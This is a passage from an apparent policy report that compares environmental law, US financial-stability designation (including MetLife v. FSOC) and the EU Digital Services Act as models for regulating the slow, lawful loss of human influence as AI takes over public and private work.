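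Switzerland also pointed out that its emissions were a tiny part of the world's. The judges replied that a state can't excuse itself by pointing to other states, and that it can be held responsible if the measures it neglected would have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. They found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had missed its own targets and had not set a national carbon budget, a limit on its total future emissions. They also found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association.

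The Swiss parliament responded within weeks by declaring that the country already did enough. Critics of the judgment say judges took over a decision that belongs to voters, in a country that votes on such matters unusually often. The objection would be even more awkward in a case about gradual disempowerment, because the plaintiffs would be asking unelected judges to protect voters' influence.

### Smuha's proposals for AI

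Smuha drew on environmental law in 2021 to propose similar mechanisms for AI. A public body that wanted to use an AI system in its decisions would first assess the system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would publish the assessment, invite comments, and evaluate the system regularly during use.

In the handover example, this would be most useful near the beginning. A retired clerk could point out that in ten years nobody would know how to assess a benefit claim, and the ministry could decide to keep a small team in training, which would cost much less to start in the first year than in the tenth. But an assessment of one system would mostly record its advantages, such as quicker decisions. It would need something like the 1978 definition to capture the effect on society as a whole.

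It is also hard to decide when to do an assessment. A dam can be assessed before someone approves it, but the ministry loses its expertise one retirement at a time, and no single retirement would trigger an assessment. Regular evaluation would help if it covered the remaining staff as well as the software. Assessments on the American scale would not help, because a document that took four years to write would describe a system the ministry had probably replaced.

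Smuha also recommends an independent body to monitor AI's effects on society, modelled on the European Environment Agency, which collects and publishes information for policymakers and the public. This suits slow, lawful change better than any of the other mechanisms, because monitoring does not require a culprit or a wrongful act. The body would also examine the banks, the employers and the ministries together, a task that Buzbee's theory suggests separate regulators will neglect.

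In climate policy, measurement came decades before regulation. Scientists began continuous readings of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958. The Congressional Research Service traces federal climate research programmes to a 1978 law and notes that Congress required an annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions in 1992. None of these laws told any agency to reduce emissions. When the EPA had to decide how much cars contributed, it had emissions data for 1990 to 2007, without which it could not have calculated the 4.3% figure. Nobody has a comparable series of measurements for human influence, and in the handover example most of the change happens within ten years.

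The remaining proposal is a set of rights modelled on Aarhus. People could obtain information about the AI systems that public authorities use, including systems bought from private suppliers. They could also comment on planned systems and go to court if an authority ignored the rules. Smuha suggests exploring whether these rights should also apply to private services that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media. The newsrooms' ranking systems might qualify, but an ordinary employer's payroll software probably would not.

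A right to sue without proof of individual harm would remove the obstacle that defeats most complaints about diffuse harm. But it would also let anyone who disliked a useful system delay it, including a supplier that had lost the contract, while benefit claimants kept waiting. The right is also only as strong as the duties that people can enforce with it. Citizens could make the benefits ministry publish a missing assessment, but they could not have the handover declared unlawful if no law limited it. The Swiss women's association could rely on emission targets that Switzerland had set and missed, whereas no country has set a target for how much influence its people should keep.

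### A unit for lost influence

Environmental law can divide responsibility for climate change because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect wherever it comes from. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C. If a source emits E billion tonnes, its contribution is therefore roughly

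ΔT ≈ 0.45°C × E / 1,000.

Officials can add these contributions together, trace each to a fleet or a country, and compare the total with a limit. The 4.3% in the endangerment finding and the EPA's later estimate of 0.037°C depend on having a common unit, and so would the national carbon budget that Switzerland had failed to set.

Some effects of the handovers are just as easy to count. A monitoring body could record how many benefit claims a person reviews, how many trained assessors the ministry still employs, what share of public revenue comes from wages, and how much political news humans write. But these figures can't be combined into a single total, because nobody knows how many assessors should count as much as one percentage point of revenue from wages.

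Contributions to climate change are easier to add up than losses of human influence, because greenhouse gases can be compared by the heat they trap, and human influence has no agreed equivalent. Even so, the common unit for greenhouse gases depends on a choice of time period. Officials count a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide if they consider its effect over a century, and as about 80 if they consider twenty years.

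Smuha acknowledges that harm to abstract interests is harder to measure than an oil spill, and proposes dividing an interest into more concrete parts. The World Justice Project does this in its Rule of Law Index, which scores countries on how their legal systems work in practice. An index of human influence could follow the same method. Like a reading of the carbon dioxide in the air, it would measure an overall condition, in this case that of a whole country. It would not show how much each ministry or supplier had contributed, so it might support a finding of endangerment but not one of contribution.

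Dividing up responsibility may not make sense here, because the effect of each contribution can depend on how many came before. A ministry might lose the first half of its trained clerks without much consequence but be unable to function after losing the last ten. The same is true of Wright's sleeping pills. The Clean Air Act deals with this by treating a whole class of vehicles as one contributor. An AI law could do the same with ministries or suppliers, but legislators would have to choose the classes without a measurement to guide them.

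Pollution is also easier to give up. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol and people could still drive. In the handover example, the ministry saves money by doing without the clerks, so it could not restore their involvement and keep the savings. A limit on handovers would always sacrifice some of their benefit, so its supporters would have to say how much human influence was worth.

A regulator might do better to measure whether people could take the work back. Once a year, the benefits ministry could switch off its AI system for a week and record

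R = claims decided on time without the system / claims due that week.

R might be 0.9 in the first year and 0.02 in the tenth. A statute could set a minimum R for each essential service, so the regulator would not have to compare ministries with banks or prove that anyone had suffered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar distinction between delegation that people can reverse and disempowerment that they cannot. The drill would be expensive and would delay some claimants' payments. It would also leave out the tax figures, so a ministry with enough clerks to process the claims could pass every year even if the government no longer needed the country's wage-earners.

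## US financial stability law: designating firms before they fail

US financial law lets officials place extra duties on a company that has harmed nobody, because its collapse could harm others. Lawyers call this decision a designation, and use the same word for an automatic threshold with the same effect. Congress gave officials the power to make these decisions in 2010, after a crisis that most bank supervisors had not foreseen. Officials have since used it on four companies, none of which is still designated.

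### Prudent banks and a fragile system

A bank can protect itself in ways that hurt other banks, so sound banks don't guarantee a sound system. Before 2008, supervisors mainly checked whether each bank could pay its own debts, and it seemed reasonable to assume that this would keep the whole system sound.

Take an invented bank with $100 billion of assets and $95 billion of debts. The remaining $5 billion is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Its supervisor wants capital of at least 5% of assets. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital, which is enough to support only

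$4 billion / 0.05 = $80 billion

of assets. The bank therefore sells $19 billion of them and repays debt. A loss of 1% has made it sell almost a fifth of what it owns.

Any supervisor would approve of one bank doing this. But if fifty banks hold the same kind of mortgage security and all sell at once, the price drops again. Another 1% fall would make the hypothetical bank sell about $15 billion more. The banks have spread the losses by obeying the supervisory rule that keeps each one safe. In the handover example, each ministry and employer likewise has a good reason for its own handover to AI, but the handovers cause trouble in combination.

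Supervisors also oversaw only part of the financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that neither Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, nor AIG, an insurer, faced federal safety rules comparable to those for ordinary banks. State officials supervised AIG's American insurance companies, while another part of the group sold protection against default on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. When mortgage securities lost value, AIG could not meet its trading partners' demands for collateral. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent AIG $85 billion because it feared what AIG's failure would do to those partners.

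Economists already called this danger "systemic risk". Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term through the financial literature of the 1980s and 1990s and a 1990 report on payments between banks. They quote a 2008 definition, in which some event sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". The EU has since applied the term to very large online platforms and AI models, but in finance it has usually meant a shock that spreads until the system breaks down.

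### Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of existing regulators, instead of the single systemic-risk regulator some reformers wanted. The Council's ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal agencies and an independent insurance expert. Buzbee's theory suggests that separate agencies will neglect a problem they share, and the Council at least has the job of watching the whole financial system. However, it can do little about most of the risks it finds except make recommendations. In fifteen years it has used its formal power to recommend rules to an agency only once, on money market funds in 2012.

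The Council's strongest power is in Section 113 (12 U.S.C. §5323), which lets it place a "nonbank financial company" under Federal Reserve supervision. This requires a two-thirds vote, or seven votes when every seat is filled, and the Treasury Secretary must vote in favor. Large bank holding companies come under stricter rules automatically because of their size.

The Council can designate a company if it finds that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States, or that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could do so. Under the distress standard, officials imagine the company in serious trouble and ask who else would suffer. The activities standard does not mention distress, so in principle it could cover a thriving company that endangers others by the way it operates.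 The Council relied on the distress standard for all four companies.

A designated company has to meet the Federal Reserve's requirements on capital, ready cash, risk management and exposure to any single borrower or trading partner. It must also write a resolution plan for winding it up without chaos. Under the U.S. Code, these rules are meant to "prevent or mitigate risks" to financial stability. The Council therefore designates a company based on a prediction, and doesn't have to show that the company broke a rule, deceived a customer or lost anyone's money.

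The Council still has to name a company and explain how the damage would spread. Its 2012 guidance described three routes. The failing company's creditors and trading partners might lose so much that they got into difficulty. The company might sell assets in a hurry and drive down prices, as in the example of the fifty banks. Or it might stop providing a service that others relied on and could not quickly replace. The Council therefore predicts the effects of a failure that has not happened, rather than tracing harm back to its cause, as a consumer regulator does after a fire.

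The Council can designate a company only if at least 85% of its revenues or assets are financial, so it could not designate the five AI suppliers in the handover example even if every bank in the country depended on them. It can study them, because the Act requires it to identify risks that arise outside finance as well. At its July 2026 meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), members heard from their working group on AI and discussed its implications for the labour market. If they found a danger that no agency had the power to address, they could ask Congress for a new law, but Congress has not acted on any of the Council's recommendations.

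### What happened to the four companies

The Council designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, in July 2013. It added two insurers, Prudential Financial that September and MetLife in December 2014. There is no public record of it starting the process for any other firm since then.

GE Capital is the best example of the law working. It disposed of $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term funding by 86% and reorganised itself, and the Council released it from designation in June 2016. Designation gave General Electric a reason to shrink its lending arm, in addition to its business reasons.

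The evidence for releasing the insurers was weaker. The Council released AIG from designation in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, and published its reasons with much of the supporting data redacted. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury Secretary, said in 2019 that designation had "encouraged all these companies to de-risk". That is easier to believe of GE Capital than of Prudential, whose total assets grew while it was designated. Jeremy Kress, a legal scholar, called Prudential's release "unwise and illegal" in the title of a 2018 article.

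The insurers also never had to follow the rules that designation was supposed to bring. The Federal Reserve issued an order for GE Capital in July 2015, but it struggled to adapt bank rules to insurers and never finished any for them. As a result, the Federal Reserve could not clearly explain how designation would help.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that the policy may have been politically untenable. With so few companies on the list, each could complain that its rivals had an unfair advantage. Insurers could call designation an indirect form of federal control over an industry that Congress had left to the states, and fund managers reportedly defeated the idea early on.

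In 2012, under a different part of the Act, the Council designated eight payment, clearing and settlement systems, and all eight are still on the list. They kept their existing regulators. Their new duties concerned risk management, which was familiar to them, and in return they gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. Anyone drafting a law to designate AI suppliers might learn more from these eight than from the insurers, because companies have less reason to fight a designation that benefits them.

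### MetLife v. FSOC

The Council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, after twelve meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions from it. MetLife sued. Congress had told courts to overturn a designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", a test that normally favours the government. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) overturned the designation anyway, for three reasons.

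One of Judge Collyer's objections concerned how the Council assessed vulnerability. The Council's 2012 guidance sorted the evidence into six categories. Size, connections with other firms and a lack of substitutes would show how much damage a company's distress could do. Heavy borrowing, reliance on short-term funds and light regulation would show how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed the distress and used all six categories to judge the damage. The Council's lawyers insisted that its policy had not changed, but Judge Collyer held that it had. An agency may change its policy, but it must admit the change and explain it.

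The Council had also not shown how MetLife's distress would lead to the damage. It calculated, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of one type of MetLife security and "could sustain losses", without estimating how much. It declined to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from the total exposure, because creditors who seized and sold the collateral would push down prices for others. That is a fair description of how trouble spread in 2008, but the Council did not estimate the size of the effect. "[A] summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," Collyer wrote. The distress standard required a causal connection between MetLife's trouble and severe damage to the financial system. Collyer observed that reasoning from the company's connections alone would have suited the standard based on size and connections, which the Council had not used.

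Finally, the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had held that an agency told to regulate when "appropriate" had to consider cost. Section 113 requires the Council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it finds appropriate. Collyer counted cost as one of these, because billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more likely to fail. The Council answered that nobody could know the cost until the Federal Reserve had written the rules, but it had originally said that cost was irrelevant.

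The reasoning about cost is the most debatable part of the judgment, because other sections of the Dodd-Frank Act expressly require officials to weigh costs and benefits and Section 113 does not. On vulnerability, Collyer held only that the Council had to follow its own published method or explain why it had abandoned it. She did not hold that the Act itself requires proof that a company is likely to get into trouble.

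There is still a serious question about whether a regulator should have to estimate the chance of failure. Let p be the chance that a company collapses in a given year, L the damage to the economy if it does, r the share of the expected damage that designation would prevent, and C the annual cost of designation. Designation is worthwhile if

r × p × L > C.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is $2 trillion, r is a quarter and C is $1 billion. Designation then pays for itself if p is above 0.2%, or one in 500. But MetLife was founded in 1868 and had never collapsed, so officials could hardly tell from its record whether the true chance was one in 300 or one in 1,000. Credit ratings may not help either, since AIG's was high until the week of its rescue. Officials who must prove p may therefore never act. But if they can simply assume a collapse, they could justify designating almost any large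 company, and MetLife was entitled to object to that.

The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case, and the appeals court dismissed it in January 2018. One trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, but the Council's members must have noticed that it showed companies' lawyers where a designation is open to challenge.

### Whether distress must be likely

The Council has rewritten its guidance twice since 2012 and is trying to rewrite it a third time. The versions differ on whether officials must show that a company is likely to get into trouble.

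The 2012 guidance was ambiguous. The Council committed itself to assessing vulnerability, then denied in the MetLife case that this meant assessing likelihood.

In December 2019, under Mnuchin, the Council expressly required itself to assess a company's likelihood of distress as part of a cost-benefit analysis. It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and only if existing regulators could not deal with the risky activity across the whole market. Regulators have adopted almost no market-wide rules against systemic risk since then, though the approach seems sensible because such rules do not single out one company. The Council also raised the threshold for the damage it had to foresee to the economy from "significant" to "severe".

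In November 2023, under Janet Yellen, the next Treasury Secretary, the Council removed what it called "unwarranted hurdles". It no longer had to assess the likelihood of distress, carry out a cost-benefit analysis or try market-wide rules before designating a company. It changed its policy openly this time, which met Collyer's objection about vulnerability. Dropping the cost-benefit analysis was riskier, because that part of the ruling rested on the statute and not on the Council's own promises. The new approach was never tested in court, because the Council didn't designate any companies under it.

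In March 2026, the Council voted unanimously to publish a proposal that would bring back most of the 2019 approach, according to the U.S. Treasury. The proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would again require a cost-benefit analysis and an assessment of how likely a firm is to fall into financial distress, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as consistent with the MetLife ruling. The Council would quantify that likelihood where it could, assuming that the whole industry was already under stress. Even under this stricter approach, it would not have to find that distress was "reasonably likely", because financial failures are so hard to predict.

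The consumer group Public Citizen and two allies objected in their *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. The Council was still working on the final text in July. At its 29 September meeting, it moved on to household finances, fraud and its own budget (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026).

Under the 2026 proposal, the Council would also consider "impediments to economic growth", including unduly burdensome regulation, when it looks for risks to financial stability. The proposal also says that technological innovation can strengthen stability. If a banking regulator required every bank to keep enough trained loan officers to work without AI, the Council might treat that requirement as a possible risk to financial stability.

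### A system that keeps working

The proposal also lists the questions the Council would ask about any potential risk. What shock or other development could trigger it? How would the effects spread, and what would they do to the financial system? Could they impair lending or markets badly enough to damage the wider economy?

By the tenth year of the handover example, the banks have given most of their loan decisions to AI. Customers get an answer in minutes, loans cost less and perhaps fewer borrowers default. There has been no shock, and losses aren't spreading between banks. Financial intermediation, moving money from savers to borrowers, works better than it did in the first year, so an honest official would have to report that the system had become healthier.

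Some of the Council's measurements would even improve as people's dependence grew. One of those it proposes to use is distance to default, which compares a company's assets with its debts and with how much the value of the assets fluctuates. A simple version is

distance to default = (V − D) / (σ × V),

where V is the value of the assets, D is the debts and σ is the typical yearly fluctuation as a fraction of V. Suppose an AI supplier begins with assets worth $100 billion, debts of $60 billion and a fluctuation of 20%. Its score is 2. Ten years later no ministry can manage without it, so its income is large and steady. Its assets are worth $400 billion, its debts are unchanged and the fluctuation is down to 15%, which gives a score of about 5.7. The supplier is much less likely to fail, partly because its customers can no longer leave.

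One danger in the example would fit the law's idea of a crisis. If many banks used the same AI supplier and its systems stopped, they might all be unable to lend on the same day. A financial regulator could prevent this by making each bank keep a second AI supplier on standby. That would protect well against a crash, but it would give each bank even less reason to employ people who could take over.

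The resolution plan could be more useful. A designated financial company must plan for its own orderly failure while it is still healthy. Legislators could adapt this for AI by requiring each ministry to plan how it would decide benefit claims without its AI supplier, and to test the plan in a yearly drill like the one suggested for the benefits ministry. For the plan to be believable, the ministry would have to keep some trained staff. Officials would not need to predict when the supplier might fail or show that failure was likely.

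A broader power to designate companies that threaten human influence would be harder to write. Congress could leave "financial stability" undefined in the Dodd-Frank Act because everyone had just lived through a crisis in which credit dried up, businesses failed and millions of people lost their jobs. The Council and MetLife disagreed about whether MetLife could cause another such crisis, but they agreed that it would be a disaster. There is no similar agreement about lost influence. In the handover example, some citizens would think that by the tenth year the country had lost control of its government, while others would point to the shorter queues. An official would have to settle that disagreement before deciding which company to blame.

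The Treasury Secretary's veto would also be a problem if highly automated companies came to supply most public revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The Secretary would then be deciding whether to burden the companies that fund the government. An automatic threshold, like the one for large bank holding companies, would leave less to the Secretary's discretion.

### Designation by market position

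Competition regulators can designate a company without having to imagine its collapse. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, the European Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and has an entrenched position. The law presumes this of a company with at least €7.5 billion of annual EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion, if its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, though the company can contest the presumption. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own products above its rivals' in search results, even if nobody has proved that this caused harm. In the UK, under a 2024 act, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" if it has substantial and entrenched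 market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. The authority can then write rules for that company. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search, which covered the AI-generated summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. Because these duties follow from size and entrenchment, a similar law could apply to an AI supplier whose systems worked perfectly. But five suppliers that competed hard might not qualify, and both laws aim at fair dealing and competition between companies. Such powers could help the benefits ministry change suppliers every year, but the ministry would still have nobody who could assess a claim.

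## The EU Digital Services Act: systemic risks to civic discourse

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules require the largest services to assess and reduce their negative effects on "civic discourse", even if everything they carry is legal. The EU therefore kept a version of the harm to society that British ministers had dropped from their own bill. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and in 2026 began to fine companies for neglecting systemic risks. Those fines concerned unsafe toys and counterfeit goods, not public debate.

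### Designation by number of users

The strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as "very large" under Article 33. The Commission designated the first 19 in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store and Google Search (Rijo, *Explaining systemic risk*, 2026). By the end of August 2026 there were 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026).

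Amazon argued before the EU's General Court that online marketplaces do not pose systemic risks. The court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025, holding that legislators were entitled to presume such risks from services with more than 45 million users. The Commission therefore only has to count a service's users, whereas with MetLife, US officials first had to predict a disaster.

Counting users is a crude test, though. Ten news apps with 40 million users each could carry most of Europe's news, and none would have to assess its systemic risks.

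### The four groups of risk

Article 34 requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks of its service in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects on public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

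This wording loosens all three premises. The harm can be any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect on civic discourse, so no individual has to suffer it. Whoever runs the service is responsible. The risk may come from the service's design or from how people use it, so a company also has to consider the actions of others, such as people who run networks of fake accounts.

The Act defines neither "systemic risk" nor "civic discourse", although Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act does. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, suggest that companies consider how many people an effect could reach, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. This comes close to the distinction between reversible delegation and irreversible disempowerment. But recitals guide how a law is read and create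 no duties of their own.

Companies must also examine how the service recommends and moderates content, as well as its terms and conditions, advertising and use of data. Rijo explains that a single illegal post is a problem for moderators, while the risk is systemic if the ranking, advertising and interface combine to spread such posts widely.

A company must repeat the assessment every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Yearly assessments suit slow change better than SB 53's incident reports, because someone could compare the tenth assessment with the first. But companies only have to keep the supporting documents for three years. By the tenth year of the handover example, the company that ranks the news could legally have deleted the data that would show how much had changed.

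### Mitigation and outside checks

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. It could change its interface, test and adapt its recommender system, hire more moderators or label synthetic images. The choice is mostly the company's, but it must consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, because deleting too much is also a risk.

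An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year, and the company must publish the assessment and the audit report. It also pays a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Article 40 gives outside researchers two routes to data, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Vetted researchers can request a company's internal data if their work helps detect systemic risks or judge whether the company's measures are adequate. Others, including people at non-profit groups, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This access matters for diffuse harm because users can't see an effect that appears only when somebody compares what millions of them saw.

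### A fine for a bad assessment

On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million because its 2024 risk assessment was poor. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It also did not properly examine how its recommendations and its payments to influencers could spread illegal products.

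To show that Temu had underestimated the danger, the Commission hired an independent organisation to buy products on its site. A very high percentage of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys it tested contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

Temu's offence was its failure to assess the risk, so the Commission didn't have to find a child who had choked or connect a particular seller to a particular injury. A company can therefore breach Article 34 without an identified victim. A social network that never examined how its ranking affected elections would be in breach even if every post on it was legal and every voter was satisfied.

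The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July. This time, the fine covered both the duty to assess risks and the separate duty to reduce them (PPC Land, 2026, *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures*). AliExpress had overestimated how well its system detected illegal products and underestimated its moderators' workload, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The company called the fine "disproportionate" (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*) and said it would appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

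These fines show that the Commission can enforce Articles 34 and 35. Jahangir (2026), in *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*, counts three DSA fines up to 20 July, totalling €870 million. Of that, €750 million was for failures to assess or reduce systemic risks. The other €120 million was a fine on the social network X in December 2025 for breaching more concrete duties. X sold "verified" badges without properly checking who bought them, kept an inadequate archive of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

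### Other cases, and the missing one

The Commission can also accept binding commitments from a company, or issue preliminary findings, which are formal accusations that the company may answer before any decision. The main steps up to early December 2026 were these:

| Date | Service | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Commitments | Rewards for watching videos |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Commitments and preliminary findings | Illegal products |
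| October 2025 | Facebook, Instagram, TikTok | Preliminary findings | Researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Badges, advertising archive, researchers' access |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Commitments | Advertising archive |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary findings | Addictive design |
| 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary findings | Users under 13; addictive design |
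| 2026 | Four pornography sites | Preliminary findings | Access by children |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Assessing the risk of illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Assessing and reducing the same risk |
| November 2026 | Temu | Preliminary findings | Reducing that risk |
| December 2026 | Facebook, Instagram | Preliminary findings | Scam advertisements |

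In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a survey for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) finds that much of the enforcement work involves children's safety. She considers the scrutiny of design perhaps the most significant development.

TikTok's case shows that the Commission will act against a lawful product. Its preliminary findings criticise features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos and can put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". No law bans infinite scroll, and no single video causes the alleged harm. But that harm is compulsive use, which happens to individuals and which a doctor could recognise. A British regulator could consider something similar as cumulative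 psychological harm.

None of the steps in the table is a finding about civic discourse, although the Commission has opened cases on it. In December 2024 it began proceedings over TikTok's handling of elections. A little-known candidate had just won the first round of Romania's presidential election after campaigning on TikTok, and the constitutional court had annulled the result because of suspected manipulation. The Commission asked whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risk of people exploiting its recommender system, and how it handled paid political content. This case has a date, an election and a suspected manipulator, so it resembles the faulty heater much more than the handover example.

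Another case came closer to slow, lawful change. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, partly over its policy of showing users less political content. Nobody had posted anything illegal, and many users probably liked the change, but the Commission asked whether Meta had assessed the policy's effect on civic discourse. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would bring political content back. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings in the same proceedings about scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements of investments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

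X's case followed a similar course. The Commission opened it in December 2023 to examine, among other things, X's effect on civic discourse, but the fine two years later concerned badges, advertisements and data. Officials may be finishing the easier parts first, but scams, unsafe toys and missing records are also much easier to prove than harm to civic discourse.

### What to measure

The Commission could contradict Temu because anyone can buy a charger and test it. Product safety law already defined a safe charger. There is no equivalent test for public debate, so it would be hard to show that a company had underestimated its effect on that debate.

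The companies' own reports don't solve this problem. The Commission and a board of national regulators published a first overview of them in November 2025. According to Rijo, whose account concentrates on advertising, Bing's 2024 assessment recorded a risk that biased targeting could affect protected groups' access to critical services. Job advertisements that platforms showed mainly to one sex were listed under discrimination. These effects can be counted. For elections, companies reported practices that included banning AI-generated content in political advertisements, but a list of company actions doesn't show whether public debate got better or worse.

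Annual reporting doesn't guarantee progress either. The European Commission found that the risk from scam advertisements had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments.

Some aspects of civic discourse are measurable. Suppose a search service answers questions about politics and cites news publishers, and let pᵢ be the share of citations that go to publisher i. Economists measure concentration with a formula that would give the effective number of publishers:

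N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If ten publishers each get a tenth of the citations, N is 10. If, a few years later, one publisher gets half and five others get a tenth each, N falls to 1 / (0.25 + 0.05), or about 3.3. The company could publish N every year at little cost, and a steady fall would be visible long before anyone complained.

But the DSA doesn't say how low N may go. N might fall because one publisher does better reporting than the rest. It might also stay at 10 while all ten newsrooms come to write their articles with the same AI system, as they could in the handover example. A regulator who wanted to act on N would need several other measurements and would then have to decide what a healthy debate looks like, a decision regulators never face with an unsafe charger.

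### ChatGPT as a search engine

AI chatbots came under the DSA through its rules for search engines. Bing was one of the first designated services, and in May 2024 the Commission ordered Microsoft to supply information about the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including the risk of misleading voters. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that on 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to be designated.

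OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT meets this definition when it searches the web, but it often answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". They think ordinary chat may still count as a "related system", which the risk assessment would have to cover.

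If ChatGPT's answers nudged ten million adults towards one political party, British law would let OpenAI ignore the effect. EU law would require the company to assess it if the answers came from the search function. If they came from the model alone, lawyers could dispute whether that requirement applied.

The designation also covers the chatbot's effect on news publishers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should examine how its choice of citations affects publishers' visibility, since media pluralism is one of the fundamental rights in Article 34. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites. The summaries are lawful and popular, and the harm under investigation is to a public good, so the outcome may show how much researchers can learn about gradual change through Article 40.

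OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with its new duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

Most of the handover example falls outside the DSA, however broadly the Commission reads "related systems", for much the same reasons as it falls outside the UK's Online Safety Act. If the company that ranks the news had enough users, it could have a duty to consider whether its ranking narrowed public debate, and perhaps to change the ranking. But it would only have to assess the risks from its own service. If all the newsrooms had already replaced their reporters with AI, a better ranking would give readers a wider choice of articles, but AI would still have written all of them.

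### The Swedish National Board of Trade's analysis

In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), written for Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), Heidi Lund argues that EU law still overlooks the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems. In an interview the agency published about the analysis, she said that EU regulation focuses on "individual harm, identifiable incidents, and clear causality". Lund, working from trade policy, arrived at nearly the same three premises that this report describes.

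Lund sorts the overlooked risks by what they affect. Informational risks concern what people can find out, such as when misleading content crowds out reliable content. Cognitive risks concern how people interpret it, such as when groups stop agreeing on which sources deserve trust. Behavioural risks concern what people do, such as when an app's design makes them dependent on it. In each case, millions of recommendations pushing the same way might cause harm even though a single one does not.

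The evidence is uneven. Kommerskollegium concedes that researchers still dispute how large filter bubbles are and how much they matter. Its firmest example is an experiment with 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. Most saw a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. The researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes, or one for every 180 people in the experiment. Nobody suffered, and higher turnout is usually welcome, but a company that showed the reminder only to people likely to support one party could use the same small effect to decide a close election.

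Lund's main complaint about the DSA is its enforcement. The Act recognises risks to civic discourse, but it has no "enforceable thresholds" at which a regulator must act on the cumulative erosion of democracy when nothing illegal has happened. The record so far supports this. Where the Commission has imposed fines for systemic risk, other laws had already determined which products were illegal, which gave it the standard that the DSA lacks for civic discourse.

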